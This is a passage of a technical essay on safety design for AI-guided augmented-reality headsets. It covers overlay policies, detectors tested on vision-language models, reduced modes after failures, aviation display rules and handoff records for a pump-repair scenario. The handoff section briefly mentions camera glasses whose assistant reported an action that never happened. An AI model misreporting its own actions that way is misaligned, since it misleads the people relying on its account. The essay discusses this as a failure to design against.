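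A lease would fit this framework, though none of the ten policies concerns an overlay's age. Its condition would be "the lease has expired" and its mechanism would be "remove the object". Removal is always allowed, so the lease couldn't conflict with any other policy.

### Checks on every frame

Arya checks some policies only when an application makes a request. For example, it can refuse a head-locked object when the application tries to create it. On every frame, Arya rechecks policies about what an overlay covers, because a person can walk behind an arrow that hasn't moved, or the wearer can turn her head.

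In each frame, the system updates its map of the real scene, checks every object against the policies and applies the resulting limits. It then processes new requests from applications under the same limits. Otherwise, an application whose arrow had just been made transparent could request full opacity and get it for one frame. By repeating the request, it could make the arrow flash over a pedestrian indefinitely.

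When the pedestrian has gone, Arya raises the limit and notifies the application, which decides whether to make the arrow opaque again. Arya doesn't restore the old opacity itself, because the arrow may no longer be relevant. As a side effect, an arrow that fades after its application has hung will stay faded, which is the right outcome because no working application is controlling it. Arya also doesn't disclose which policy was involved, since that could reveal to the application that a person was standing there.

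### Tests in a simulator

Lebeck and colleagues tested Arya in the Unity game engine, using virtual scenes of a home, a drive and an office in place of the real world. Two applications ran in each scene and misbehaved in ways the policies should stop. In the home, a virtual cat darted about and a spider stayed fixed in the wearer's view. On the drive, advertisements covered pedestrians. In the office, a model of a car hid an exit sign. Arya enforced nine of the ten policies in these scenes. The scenes did not test the tenth, which disables input to transparent objects, because the prototype had too little user input.

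The team then measured how much each policy slowed the prototype, using 500 overlapping objects that all moved and broke the policy on every frame. With no policy active, the prototype ran at 51.4 frames per second. The last column below shows each drop in frame rate as extra time per frame.

| Policy | Frames per second | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | – |
| Limit an object's speed | 51.3 | under 0.1 ms |
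| Don't cover pedestrians or road signs | 49.0 | 1.0 ms |
| Don't come too close to the wearer | 48.0 | 1.4 ms |
| Disable input to transparent objects | 43.8 | 3.4 ms |
| Don't cover exit signs | 43.7 | 3.4 ms |
| Don't fill too much of the view | 39.2 | 6.1 ms |
| Don't cover another application's objects | 32.3 | 11.5 ms |

The slowest policy works out which of 500 objects are in front of which others. This adds 11.5 milliseconds, which would take up an entire frame at 90 frames per second. An early version ran at under two frames per second until the researchers stopped it from rechecking objects it had already processed.

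Few guidance applications would draw 500 objects. In a more realistic test, up to four applications shared 48 objects that continuously broke seven policies, and the effect on the frame rate was negligible. Policies also added less overhead together than the sum of their separate overheads. Refusing an object can save time. When an application repeatedly created and deleted head-locked objects, the policy against them raised the rate from 4.6 to 57.7 frames per second. The prototype is old and unoptimised, so the absolute figures matter less than the finding that simple geometric rules can run inside the drawing loop.

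### What Arya leaves out

The researchers labelled the people and signs in each simulated scene, so Arya always had their correct locations. A real recogniser will sometimes miss a pedestrian, and no policy can protect a pedestrian the system hasn't detected. Lebeck and colleagues suggest that recognisers could output confidence values and policies could combine them over several frames, but they didn't build this.

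Arya also controls when and where an overlay appears, but it does not check the overlay's content. A small, steady "open valve" arrow that does not cover the gauge breaks no policy, even if it is on the wrong valve.

Arya also has no priority scheme. Its policy against covering another application's objects makes the object in front transparent. In the home scene, this correctly hid a purchase notice that appeared in front of the cat, but it would also have hidden a gas alarm in the same place. Policy writers could exempt safety applications, since Arya lets policies apply to selected categories of application, but that would not resolve overlaps between two exempt warnings.

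### Detecting contradictions from the picture

Later researchers have used AI models to judge what overlays mean. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2025) proposes a detector for overlays that change the meaning of a real scene, for example by making people misread a warning. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies overlays that contradict each other, which is the problem at the drain valve.

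The ContrAR benchmark contains 312 short videos recorded on a Meta Quest 3, half of them with a contradiction. In one, an icon shows that a car door is unlocked while the text says it has been locked. Ten people checked the labels and largely agreed with them. The researchers then asked 11 vision-language models whether the virtual content in each video was contradictory.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 88%, but took 19.3 seconds per video. The fastest model, a small version of Qwen, took 4.1 seconds but was right only 58% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o came closest to combining accuracy and speed, with 85% in 7.3 seconds. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 56% when it received only the text from the overlays, because many of the contradictions were between words and symbols. Newer models may be faster, but 19 seconds is long enough for a technician to open a valve and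 walk away before the check finishes.

The detector also has access only to the finished picture, so it can't determine which application drew which element. It could warn the technician that "open valve" and "keep closed" disagree, but it couldn't identify which one is the orphan. The compositor already has that information and can compare an owner and a session number in microseconds. Picture-based detection is more useful for contradictions that this comparison misses, such as an arrow and text from the same owner that point in different directions.

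An AI model may also help when an overlay contradicts the real scene, though GPT-5 had trouble with this. In one video, an arrow led to a lift that was out of order. GPT-5 identified the lift as unavailable but interpreted the arrow as showing another route.

### Detecting obstruction

An obstruction detector must identify the important real objects before it can check whether an overlay covers one. Arya's policies specify these objects in advance. ViDDAR, the checker described earlier, uses a vision-language model to identify them and dims any overlay that covers too much of one.

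It responds in about half a second, but only after the model has named the objects. A request to the model typically takes more than six seconds, and in the version that Xiu and colleagues tested, the user starts it by hand. If the technician walks from the pump to a control panel, the panel's warning light may be unprotected until she asks for a new list.

Fronk and colleagues avoid the slow model. Their application attaches graphics to a robot to show its position, battery level and messages, so the graphics drift across labels and boxes as the robot moves. A nearby server finds all text and common objects in the plain camera picture, without trying to decide which matter. If a graphic would cover more than 30% of one of them, the headset makes the graphic fully transparent. It stays hidden until it has moved at least 20 centimetres, which prevents flicker at the boundary.

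The team tested the system with 34 people who sent a robot to a series of targets, some of which they could find only by reading labels on boxes. For half of the people, the system hid obstructions. The robot graphics cut this group's average time per target from 38 to 32 seconds, but raised the other group's from about 36 to 45 seconds. For targets that required looking at the real boxes, people with the graphics took 33 seconds if the system hid obstructions and 58 seconds if it didn't.

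The same overlay helped or hindered depending on whether the system hid it at the right moments. This result is better evidence than detection accuracy because it measures what people did. But none of the participants was a warehouse worker, and the test area was only 2.4 metres square, which Fronk and colleagues acknowledge makes obstruction more likely than in a real warehouse. In their simulation of a full warehouse with ten robots, graphics covered a target label in the worker's view in only 0.4% of frames. When the team added arrows above the target boxes, the advantage of hiding graphics was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

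*Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality* (Yang, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for surgical instruments. A small model names the instruments in the picture, and another program outlines them. If the number of names matches the number of outlines, the system accepts the result. Otherwise it passes the picture to a larger model, which processes only the parts that the small model's attention marked as most relevant.

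This system was right on 87.43% of 350 pictures and took an average of 479 milliseconds. GPT-5.4, which ran in the cloud, scored 81% and took 1,292 milliseconds. The larger model alone named the instrument correctly more often than the combined system (93% against 75%), but it was right about obstruction on only 80% of pictures. Yang and colleagues suggest that a correct name can still be too specific or ambiguous for the outlining program to use. In one failure, the system mistook a scalpel for a thermometer. In another, it named a syringe correctly but couldn't outline it.

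The test was much easier than an operation. The researchers pasted virtual content onto still photographs of single instruments on surgical drapes, with no hands, tissue or movement, and no clinician validated their labels. Even so, the system was wrong on 44 of the 350 pictures. The result supports further work on the method but provides little evidence about its reliability in an operating theatre.

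### Half a second and a display frame

The table converts the time each check takes into display frames at 90 frames a second.

| Check | Time | Display frames |
|---|---|---|
| Arya's costliest policy, 500 objects | 11.5 ms | 1 |
| ARTOO-DARTU, obstruction | 346 ms | 31 |
| Yang and colleagues, obstruction | 479 ms | 43 |
| ViDDAR, obstruction | 533 ms | 48 |
| ViDDAR, obstruction, over a longer network route | 960 ms | 86 |
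| GPT-5 on ContrAR, contradiction | 19.3 s | about 1,740 |

The hardware and tasks differ, and Arya's figure leaves out recognition, so only large differences between rows are meaningful, such as the gap between one frame and 30 or more. A detector that takes half a second reacts to an obstruction after the wearer has been looking at it for that long. A driver at 30 metres per second would travel 16 metres before ViDDAR uncovered a stop sign.

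The compositor could hold back each new overlay until it passes the detector's check. A half-second delay is tolerable for an instruction like "open valve", but the check is no longer valid once the technician moves her head and the arrow shifts over the gauge.

A better arrangement is for the slow detector to find the gauge once and for the headset to store its position in the room. On every frame, the compositor then only has to calculate where the gauge is in the user's view and whether an overlay covers it. This should work well for a gauge bolted to a pump, but badly for a scalpel in a moving hand, because the stored position would be wrong almost immediately.

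### Whether to hide a warning or move it

Suppose the text of the gas alarm covers the pressure gauge. An Arya policy that protected the gauge would make the alarm transparent, as would the approach of Fronk and colleagues, and ViDDAR would dim the alarm. All three keep the real object visible at the expense of the overlay. That is sensible when the overlay is an advertisement or a robot's battery level, but here the technician would lose a warning about the air she is breathing.

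Fronk and colleagues rejected dimming the overlay as a compromise because even a half-transparent overlay can hide fine detail. For example, a user might be unable to read either an alarm or a gauge.

Moving the alarm keeps both overlays readable. A warning about gas in the room means the same thing wherever it appears. But the moved alarm may cover something else, set off the endless shuffling that Arya's designers wanted to avoid, or startle her by jumping across her view.

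A reserved strip at the edge of the display would meet most of these objections. The compositor could move text warnings only to that strip, and no other overlay could use it. With only one permitted destination, a warning couldn't move back and forth. The strip would be head-locked, so Arya's policy against such objects would need an exception. The strip might still cover the gauge, but the user could uncover it by turning her head slightly, since the strip moves with her head and the gauge doesn't.

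Some warnings can't move, such as an outline around an open hatch, which anywhere else would mark solid floor as a hole and leave the hole unmarked. Fronk and colleagues recommend that overlays tied to a physical thing keep their position and change only in appearance. They add that fading is less suitable when the person must keep monitoring the overlay. For the hatch, the compositor could reduce a filled shape to a thin border. If the border still covers something important, the compositor could hide it, show "open hatch ahead" in the strip, and play a tone.

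To apply these rules, the compositor needs to know which overlays are warnings. A fixed ranking could put independent safety warnings first, then current instructions, then labels and everything else. When two overlays collide, the lower-ranked one fades. This follows Arya's rule because fading is always less intrusive. It also can't cause a loop, because a higher-ranked overlay never fades to make room for a lower-ranked one. Warnings of equal rank can share the strip as a list.

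The safety staff who choose which warnings remain after a stop should also assign the ranks, because most developers would have a reason to give their own the top rank. Fronk and colleagues' study included no safety warnings, and the other detector studies measured whether a system detected an obstruction, not what it should do about a warning. Moving some warnings and shrinking others is therefore supported only by reasoning about what each warning means, and still needs to be tested with people who have to act on a warning.

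## Reduced modes when part of the system fails

Suppose the plant's wireless network fails just after the technician has closed both valves, when the pump is only half isolated. The last arrow's lease expires, and the headset shows a notice that guidance is lost. The headset still tracks her head, has a charged battery and holds a copy of the plant's written procedure. With graceful degradation, it drops to a reduced mode, a defined state with fewer functions, so that it can keep using what still works instead of blanking the whole display.

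Graceful degradation comes from fault-tolerant computing. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers built computers whose processors could take over each other's work. A machine with four processors could lose one and still give correct answers at about three-quarters of its speed. A headset that loses track of its position in the room, however, can keep drawing arrows at full speed on the wrong valves. Graceful degradation of an overlay therefore means dropping some functions completely rather than running all of them slightly worse.

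### From arrows to an empty view

Four modes are enough for the pump job, and each depends on fewer parts than the one above it.

| Mode | What the technician sees | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Arrows | Arrows and labels on the parts, plus text | Agent, network, tracking, display |
| 2. Text | "Close suction valve V-12" in a fixed panel, with a photograph of the valve | Agent, network, display |
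| 1. Checklist | The plant's written procedure, which she scrolls by hand | Stored file, display |
| 0. Off | The real scene and "guidance off" | Compositor, and a speaker in case the display has failed |

The text mode works only if the instructions make sense without the arrow. "Open this one" doesn't identify a part once the arrow is gone, and "the valve on your left" still depends on tracking which way the user is facing. The agent therefore has to refer to parts by tag number from the start of the job.

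In checklist mode, the list should tick only the steps that the technician or a plant sensor has confirmed, because a bad estimate by the agent may have caused the change of mode. The technician will probably work more slowly. According to Chinichian and Palm, the strongest evidence for augmented reality in factories is that it reduces time and errors in assembly and maintenance compared with paper or screen instructions. But technicians managed with checklists before they had headsets, and a checklist avoids the risk of an overlay marking the wrong valve.

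The next table applies these modes to five faults.

| Fault | What goes | What may stay | What the wearer is told | What restores full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost network | Arrows, labels and all the agent's instructions | Stored checklist | "Agent disconnected. Checklist only." | A steady connection, an instruction based on a new camera frame, and her consent |
| Lost tracking | Arrows, outlines, "left" and "right" | Text with tag numbers and photographs | "Position lost. Check the tag." | A marker on the pump that lines up again, and her consent |
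| Uncertain task step | The current instruction and automatic advance | Checklist with no step highlighted | "Step uncertain. Find your place in the list." | Her choice of step, or confirmation from plant sensors |
| Overheating or low battery | Arrows, camera recognition and the agent's text | Checklist on a dimmer display | "Battery low. Checklist only." | A cooler headset or a fresh battery, and her consent |
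| Failed display | Everything | The real scene on an optical display, and a paper copy of the procedure | A tone and the spoken words "display failed" | A repair, then a test picture that she confirms |

On a pass-through headset, a failed display also takes away her view of the room, so the spoken message should be "remove headset".

The gas alarm can stay in every row except the last, provided its signal doesn't travel over the plant's network. If it does, the notice for a lost network has to add "gas alarm unavailable", because otherwise she could take the silence to mean the air is clean.

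When only the task step is uncertain, the labels that name the valves could also stay. Removing them takes away information she could use, but it keeps the number of modes down. Five faults, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, which would be too many modes for anyone to learn.

A low battery is the easiest of these faults to plan for because it can be predicted. Suppose the battery has 4 watt-hours left, full guidance uses 12 watts and the checklist uses 4. The technician then has either 20 minutes of arrows or an hour of checklist. If the rest of the job takes half an hour, the headset should switch to the checklist now, while the pump is in a safe state, rather than 20 minutes later, when the seal housing is open.

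### Rules for changing mode

Each fault sets a limit on the highest mode available, and the compositor applies the lowest limit, much as Arya does with opacity. If tracking fails, the highest mode available is text. If the network fails, it is the checklist. If both fail, the user gets the checklist, regardless of which failed first.

```
before drawing each frame:
    limit = 3
    if tracking is bad or unchecked:
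        limit = 2
    if the agent's lease has expired,
       or the task step is uncertain or unchecked,
       or the headset is too hot or low on power:
        limit = 1
    if the display has failed or a stop is in force:
        limit = 0

    if limit ≤ mode:
        mode = limit
        timer = 0
    else:
        timer = timer + time since last frame
        if timer ≥ 10 seconds and the wearer accepts:
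            mode = mode + 1
            timer = 0

    show the notice for the current mode and fault
```

The mode drops at once but rises only after ten steady seconds, one level at a time. If a tracker fails for 0.3 seconds in every two, this wait makes the arrow disappear once, with the text staying until tracking has settled, instead of disappearing and returning 30 times a minute. However, a single glitch each minute would remove the arrows for at least ten seconds, or about 17% of the time. When the mode rises, the old arrow doesn't come back, so the agent has to send a new one.

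A ten-second wait is acceptable for someone who can stand still, but a pilot can't, so the FAA wants valid pitch and roll readings back within one second when an engine failure disturbs the electrical supply. The wait allowed for each kind of overlay should depend on how long its wearer can safely do without it.

Gradual faults also need separate thresholds for leaving a mode and returning to it. For example, if the headset drops to the checklist at 45°C, it might restore fuller guidance only after cooling to 40°C. With a single threshold, a temperature hovering around it could trigger repeated mode changes.

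When tracking degrades, the system can use the spacing between parts to decide when to remove arrows. An arrow that is off by more than half the distance between two valves could be closer to the wrong one. If the valves are 10 centimetres apart, the system should remove the arrows once the error could reach 5 centimetres, and preferably sooner.

*AI-Informed Interactive Task Guidance in Augmented Reality*, by Tekaev and de Amicis, shows how much the error can vary with camera placement. Its prototype guides the wearer of a Meta Quest Pro headset through opening a door, using a separate camera and a laptop that recognises door handles. Tekaev and de Amicis compared the calculated handle positions with ruler measurements for three camera placements. Combining their figures for the three axes gives typical errors of 2.5, 3.3 and 7.8 centimetres. By the half-distance rule, the same system would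 be accurate enough for arrows at the pump from two of those placements but not from the third. The mode should therefore depend on the error measured at the pump, not on the manufacturer's stated accuracy.

In the program above, "unchecked" has the same effect as "bad". This follows from a more general rule that when the system is uncertain, it may remove guidance but must never add any. The door prototype understandably breaks this rule by guessing whether a door opens by pushing or pulling, or which way a knob turns. If it detects no movement within a set time, it suggests the opposite.

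That is sensible at a door, where a wrong guess wastes a second. At the pump, the technician's hand may hide the wheel from the camera while she closes the valve. The agent would then detect no rotation and tell her to turn the wheel the other way, which opens the valve. When evidence is missing, it is better for the agent to withdraw the instruction and ask her whether the wheel is moving. A question or a photograph for comparison doesn't break the rule, because neither tells her to do something new.

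### When a local fallback is real

If the agent in the data centre becomes unreachable, a smaller model on the headset or a nearby computer could take over, as long as it doesn't depend on the part that failed.

The laptop in the door prototype runs the object recognition and the language model without an internet connection, which Tekaev and de Amicis present as an advantage where access is unreliable. But the headset connects to the laptop over Wi-Fi, as does the camera in the portable version, so the system could survive losing the internet but not the local network. Their tests covered speed, position error and delay, not the loss of either connection. At the pump, a laptop in the plant would help if a cable outside the site broke, but not if the technician walked behind a steel tank that blocked the Wi-Fi signal.

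A local model is a poor fallback when the system is uncertain about a task step. It usually receives the same camera frames, and Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. Using a weaker model when a stronger one is uncertain also breaks the rule about uncertainty, because it produces an instruction that the system had good reason to withhold.

Running a model locally after the network fails can cause a second fault by draining the battery. If it raises the headset's power use from 12 to 20 watts, the 4 watt-hours in the earlier example last 12 minutes instead of 20, and the headset gets hotter.

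A stored manual avoids most of these problems, but it can still be wrong because of the agent's mistakes. If the agent misidentifies the pump from a picture, it will download the wrong procedure to the headset. An "offline checklist" that the agent wrote at the start of the job can also contain its errors. The technician should load the plant's approved procedure by scanning a barcode on the pump before she begins, and the headset should show the revision number so that she can spot an old version. The paper copy is for when the display fails.

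Aircraft designers face the same difficulty with backup instruments. The FAA warns that a standby display may share power supplies, air-pressure ports and other sensors with the main displays, and asks manufacturers to show that the two are still independent.

### How cockpit displays handle bad data

Aviation has the most developed system for rating how serious a display failure is. The FAA's circular on cockpit displays gives example ratings for common failures. A "major" failure noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's work, a "hazardous" one does so severely, and a "catastrophic" one would normally destroy the aircraft. More serious failures have to be rarer. By convention, a catastrophic failure should happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours.

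| Information | Lost | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (pitch and roll), on all main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Altitude, on all main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required readings for more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Navigation, for both pilots | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Vertical speed, for both pilots | Major | Major |
| Crew alerts | Major | Major |

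Pilots who lose a display know it and can turn to another instrument, but they have no reason to look elsewhere when a display is wrong and looks normal. The FAA explains that if the engine display shows more power than the engines are producing during take-off, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle after leaving it.

Losing information can be as serious as displaying it wrongly. Losing every attitude display, including the standby, is also catastrophic. Losing every heading display is catastrophic, while misleading heading on both pilots' main displays is only major to hazardous. That comparison is uneven because the first case includes the loss of the backup. Losing the main heading while a simpler compass still works is only major. A blank display is safer than a wrong one for someone who has another source to use, so the safety of the reduced modes at the pump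 depends on the checklist and gauges that back them up.

The FAA's closest entry to an AI agent's instructions is "misleading flightcrew procedures", which it rates from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure. The same range would suit instructions at the pump such as "wipe the housing" and "loosen the bolts".

When a system detects that main flight data are lost or wrong, the FAA recommends preventing the crew from using them, for example by removing them or putting an X through the display. A failure flag should appear where the pilot normally looks for the missing information. The processor that produced the wrong value shouldn't remove or flag it, and a second processor of the same type may have the same fault. For a headset, this supports having the compositor, not the agent, control the modes.

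The FAA says the software that manages windows on a cockpit display should meet standards at least as strict as those for the most critical window it shows. By analogy, a compositor that shows a gas alarm should meet the standard for a gas alarm, even if it mostly draws arrows.

Aircraft head-up displays are a precedent for keeping some guidance after it loses alignment. In a strong crosswind, a symbol may need to sit outside the area the display can cover. The FAA wants the guidance to remain usable, with a clear sign that it no longer lines up with the outside scene. At the pump, an arrow towards a distant control room could stay if it is marked as misaligned, because an error of half a metre wouldn't matter. An arrow that picks out one of two neighbouring valves should be removed, because the same error could point to the wrong valve. According to Chinichian and Palm, how to show uncertainty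 in industrial overlays is an open research problem, so removal is the safer default.

These are examples for discussion between manufacturers and the FAA, and the circular's recommendations aren't legally binding. The circular also excludes head-mounted displays worn by pilots, according to the scope list in the FAA's draft revision. Pilots train regularly and usually have a colleague beside them, but the technician may have neither advantage.

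### A blank display and a half-finished job

Automated driving has a related idea called the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the car or its user brings about to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. For example, a car with a failing sensor might stop on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on.

Moving to a fallback state can itself cause harm if the system has misjudged the situation. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. It should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is often safer than stopping in a traffic lane.

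Unlike an automated car, a headset that guides a technician through work on a pump can't control the dangerous equipment. It can clear its display within a few hundredths of a second, which makes the display safe, but the pump stays as the technician left it, perhaps with the drain open and two of the bolts loose. The minimal risk condition for the job is a physical arrangement of valves, bolts and switches that the technician has to set by hand.

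Plant engineers should write a safe stopping point for each stage of the job before anyone starts. If both valves are closed and the drain is still shut, a technician might leave the valves alone, keep the motor locked and walk away. Once some bolts are loose, the safe stopping point depends on the pump, because tightening them again could be right for one design and dangerous for another. The engineers should decide this in advance rather than leave it to the technician or an AI agent when the housing is half open.

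If the headset can't reliably tell which step she is on, it can't choose the right stopping point. The checklist can still include one instruction that applies at every step, such as "if guidance fails, don't restore power and don't touch the housing bolts". It should be on the list from the beginning, so that she has read it before she needs it. This doesn't conflict with the rule that uncertainty never adds guidance, because the instruction is already there and doesn't depend on guessing her step. It protects her while she finds her place or hands the job to someone else.

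### Whether gradual degradation hides trouble

A system that fails in small steps can seem to work normally until its last backup fails. Suppose a local laptop takes over when the network drops, and its arrows look the same as before. If the laptop then overheats, the technician learns of the trouble only at this second failure, when the seal housing is already open and the remote expert has been out of contact for half an hour. If her view had gone blank when the network dropped, she would have stopped while it was still easy to do so.

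The system should announce the loss of a backup even when the guidance looks unchanged. The FAA treats such a loss as a failure in its own right, rating the loss of the standby displays as major even though the pilots still have all of their main ones. In the laptop example, the headset should report the lost network immediately and withhold the instruction "loosen the bolts" until the user has decided whether to continue.

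But announcements don't always work. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and the flight controls dropped to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. A message reported that protections were lost, although some remained. Other messages followed in quick succession, but none identified the cause, even though the computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

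Two of the aircraft's displays behaved in ways that a headset easily could. One was the flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot how to steer. The bars disappeared when their data became invalid and came back several times on their own, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until someone pressed a button. A pilot could reasonably take the bars' return as a sign that they were valid again. Their commands conflicted with what the pilot needed to do to escape the stall, though it isn't certain that he followed them. The bars' return without a request is the main reason for requiring the technician's consent before arrows return.

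The other was the stall warning, which stopped whenever the computers rejected the data behind it. This happened while the aircraft was deeply stalled, because the measured speed was so low. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the data valid again and set off the warning. On at least two occasions the pilot apparently reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. So removing invalid data can also mislead people, if they take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Poor training for such a failure, surprise and a breakdown in teamwork also contributed, so we can't tell from this accident how much better displays would have helped.

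Mode confusion means acting as though a system were in a different mode than it is. It is a likely explanation for the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. The pilots probably entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent.

These accidents support having few modes, making each look different, and announcing every change. The FAA advises against using a text change alone to draw attention to a change of mode. On the headset, each mode could have its own layout and border, with a short tone at every change and a notice that stays up while the mode lasts. Blinking attracts attention but soon becomes a distraction, so the FAA recommends a way to cancel any blinking that can last more than about ten seconds.

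Wearers also need to experience the reduced modes before a real failure. IFALPA wants pilots' initial and repeat training to cover the limits of head-up displays, such as their restricted field of view in crosswinds. A technician could practise by finishing a harmless job after a trainer switches off the network.

Even four modes may be too many. The text and checklist modes both show words in a panel, but only the text follows the agent's estimate of the technician's progress. If she confuses the two, she may wait for the checklist to advance or assume that the agent has checked a step when it hasn't. If this happens often in trials, the designers would do better to remove the text mode and go straight from arrows to the checklist. A driver's head-up display probably needs only two modes, arrows or no arrows, because a driver shouldn't read a checklist while travelling at 30 metres per second.

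## Handing the task to a person and resuming afterwards

A technician working on a pump sees the instruction "open drain valve V-14", but the arrow beside it points to suction valve V-12. She presses stop and the overlay disappears. The pump is only partly isolated. The agent has just confused two valves, so a person should decide what to do next. The headset still holds much of the information they need.

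Hospitals face a similar problem at every change of shift. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a medical hand-off as a transfer of both patient information and accountability. A hand-off can fail to transfer either one. If the expert receives the information but nobody settles who is in charge, he and the technician may each assume that the other is checking the valves. If the technician takes charge without the information, she is responsible for a pump whose state she doesn't know.

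### Who takes over

If the technician carries on alone, she needs the least explanation, because she has been at the pump all along and can check a valve by turning its wheel. She may still have lost her place in the procedure, because the overlay was tracking it for her. A few lines of explanation are enough if they identify the steps that nobody has verified.

The remote expert may know the procedure better than the user does, but he sees the pump only through her camera. If he takes over, he chooses the next step, but she can still refuse it or press stop again. The record has to show him the age of every picture, because a five-minute-old image of the gauge looks like a live one. He can't take over if the network has failed.

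A replacement worker can touch the pump but saw none of the earlier work, so he needs the whole record, especially if the technician has gone home or is hurt and can't answer questions. In plants where each worker hangs a personal padlock on the motor switch, the replacement should also add his before the technician removes hers, so that the switch is never unlocked.

### Five steps from agent to person

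1. The headset freezes the task state as it stood at 10:42, and the agent can no longer edit it. The pump doesn't freeze, so sensors and people can still add entries with new times.
2. The compositor names the new owner. By default this is the technician, since she is the only person within reach of the pump.
3. The headset presents the record, starting with the most dangerous doubt.
4. The new owner confirms by repeating the state of the pump and the next action, such as "discharge valve not confirmed, I'm checking it now". A tap on "OK" would show only that somebody had tapped.
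5. The compositor ends the agent's authority over the task. The stop has already silenced the agent, but a reset and a start could still give the job back to it. After this step, the agent has to pass the resumption checks described below, and a new session number blocks its late messages.

When the agent is working normally, as at an ordinary change of shift, it can keep guiding until the new owner has confirmed. After an emergency stop it can't, so the default owner has to take responsibility for the task until then. If the expert hasn't confirmed within, say, 30 seconds, the headset should notify the technician that she is still in charge. Otherwise she might wait for instructions from someone who has left his desk.

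People often start to take control before the software registers it. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed 6,206 driver takeovers from partly automated cars on real roads. In 65.6% of the takeovers made by braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. The technician could likewise have a hand on a valve wheel before she presses anything. The headset should therefore keep logging through the stop and prompt her to record what she did in the seconds before and after it.

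The danger may also continue after the transfer. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the transfer than in the five seconds before. They estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts lasted more than five seconds. Drivers tend to take over when a conflict is already developing, so the transfer may not have made anything worse. But a record that shows "driver in control" would be a poor sign of safety at that moment. Likewise, a record that shows "handoff accepted" should not be taken to mean that the pump is safe.

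### The handoff record

The record below shows the pump job one minute after the stop. On this invented pump, the motor switch and the suction valve report their positions electronically, but the other valves and the gauge don't.

| Item | Entry | Source | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Replace the seal on pump 3 | Work order | 23 min |
| Confirmed step | Motor switch off | Plant sensor | 1 s |
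| Confirmed step | Padlock on the switch | Technician, with photograph | 12 min |
| Confirmed step | Suction valve V-12 closed | Position switch | 1 s |
| Inferred step | Discharge valve V-13 closed | Agent, from her hand on the wheel | 6 min |
| Physical state | Gauge at 2 bar | Last frame with a readable dial | 5 min |
| Physical state | Drain valve V-14 shut | Last frame that showed it | 7 min |
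| Last instruction | "Open drain valve V-14", arrow on V-12 | Compositor | 1 min |
| Reason for stop | "Arrow on the wrong valve" | Technician, by voice | 50 s |
| Known hazard | Housing may be under pressure, so leave the bolts alone | Plant procedure | 23 min |

The entry for the discharge valve is the worrying one, because the agent saw her hand on the wheel and concluded that she had closed the valve, but she may have stopped halfway. The gauge reading of two bar doesn't show whether she did, since the pressure could be trapped in a fully closed pump or could come from the discharge pipe through a valve that is still open. Opening the drain is the right next step if the valve is closed, but if it is open, the water in the pipe would pour onto the floor. If the record had listed both valves simply as "closed", no one would have had a reason to check.

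The record must keep updating the age of each item after the stop. A replacement worker who opens it at 11:20 should see that the gauge reading is 42 minutes old, not five. How much age matters depends on the item. A padlock is probably still where the previous worker left it, but the pressure can change within seconds if a valve leaks.

### Saving the record outside the agent

An agent that has crashed can't write a handoff record, so the headset has to build it throughout the job. A 200-byte text entry every second would take up only about 1.4 megabytes over two hours. The headset should keep one copy in storage that the agent can't alter. It should also send a copy to a plant computer when the network allows, because the replacement worker may arrive with a different headset.

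TIM, the assistant described at the start, stores the data from each session in a separate module. McGowan and colleagues built the module so that developers could download the data and study failures afterwards. A handoff also needs separate storage for session data, but the person reading the data is at the pump and has perhaps a minute.

Each component should write only its own log entries. The position switch records the valve position, the compositor records what it displayed, and the agent records its estimates under its own name. New entries never overwrite old ones. If the agent begins to fail at 10:36 and nobody notices until 10:42, the log will contain both its mistakes and the sensor readings that contradict them.

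A summary written by the agent could be wrong, though it would be fluent and simpler to obtain. An agent that misread the valve would repeat the misreading. It could also report an action that never happened, as the camera glasses in the Dutch test did when they announced an ambulance. The record can still include the summary under the heading "agent's account, unconfirmed", because it can help someone work out why the arrow went to V-12.

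People introduce errors when they write records too. Koo, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Accuracy of Handoff by Implementing an Electronic Health Record–generated Tool*, warn of a significant risk of transcription errors when hospital staff type handoff reports. Their project generated the report from the patient's electronic record instead. For the same reason, the headset should copy the valve position directly from the switch.

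### Letting the wearer inspect the agent's estimate

A wearer who can see a wrong entry can correct it before any handoff. *RegulAR* displays the assistant's estimate of the task as a graph of steps and prerequisites, similar to TIM's. A language model builds the graph from written instructions. Every five seconds, another model receives recent camera frames and the state of the graph, names the current action, and judges whether it is in progress, complete or wrong. Ordinary code then rejects any judgement that doesn't fit the graph. The wearer sees the completed actions, the current step and what can come next on a Meta Quest 3 headset. The researchers call such a display a "shared state contract" because the user and the assistant work from the same picture of the task.

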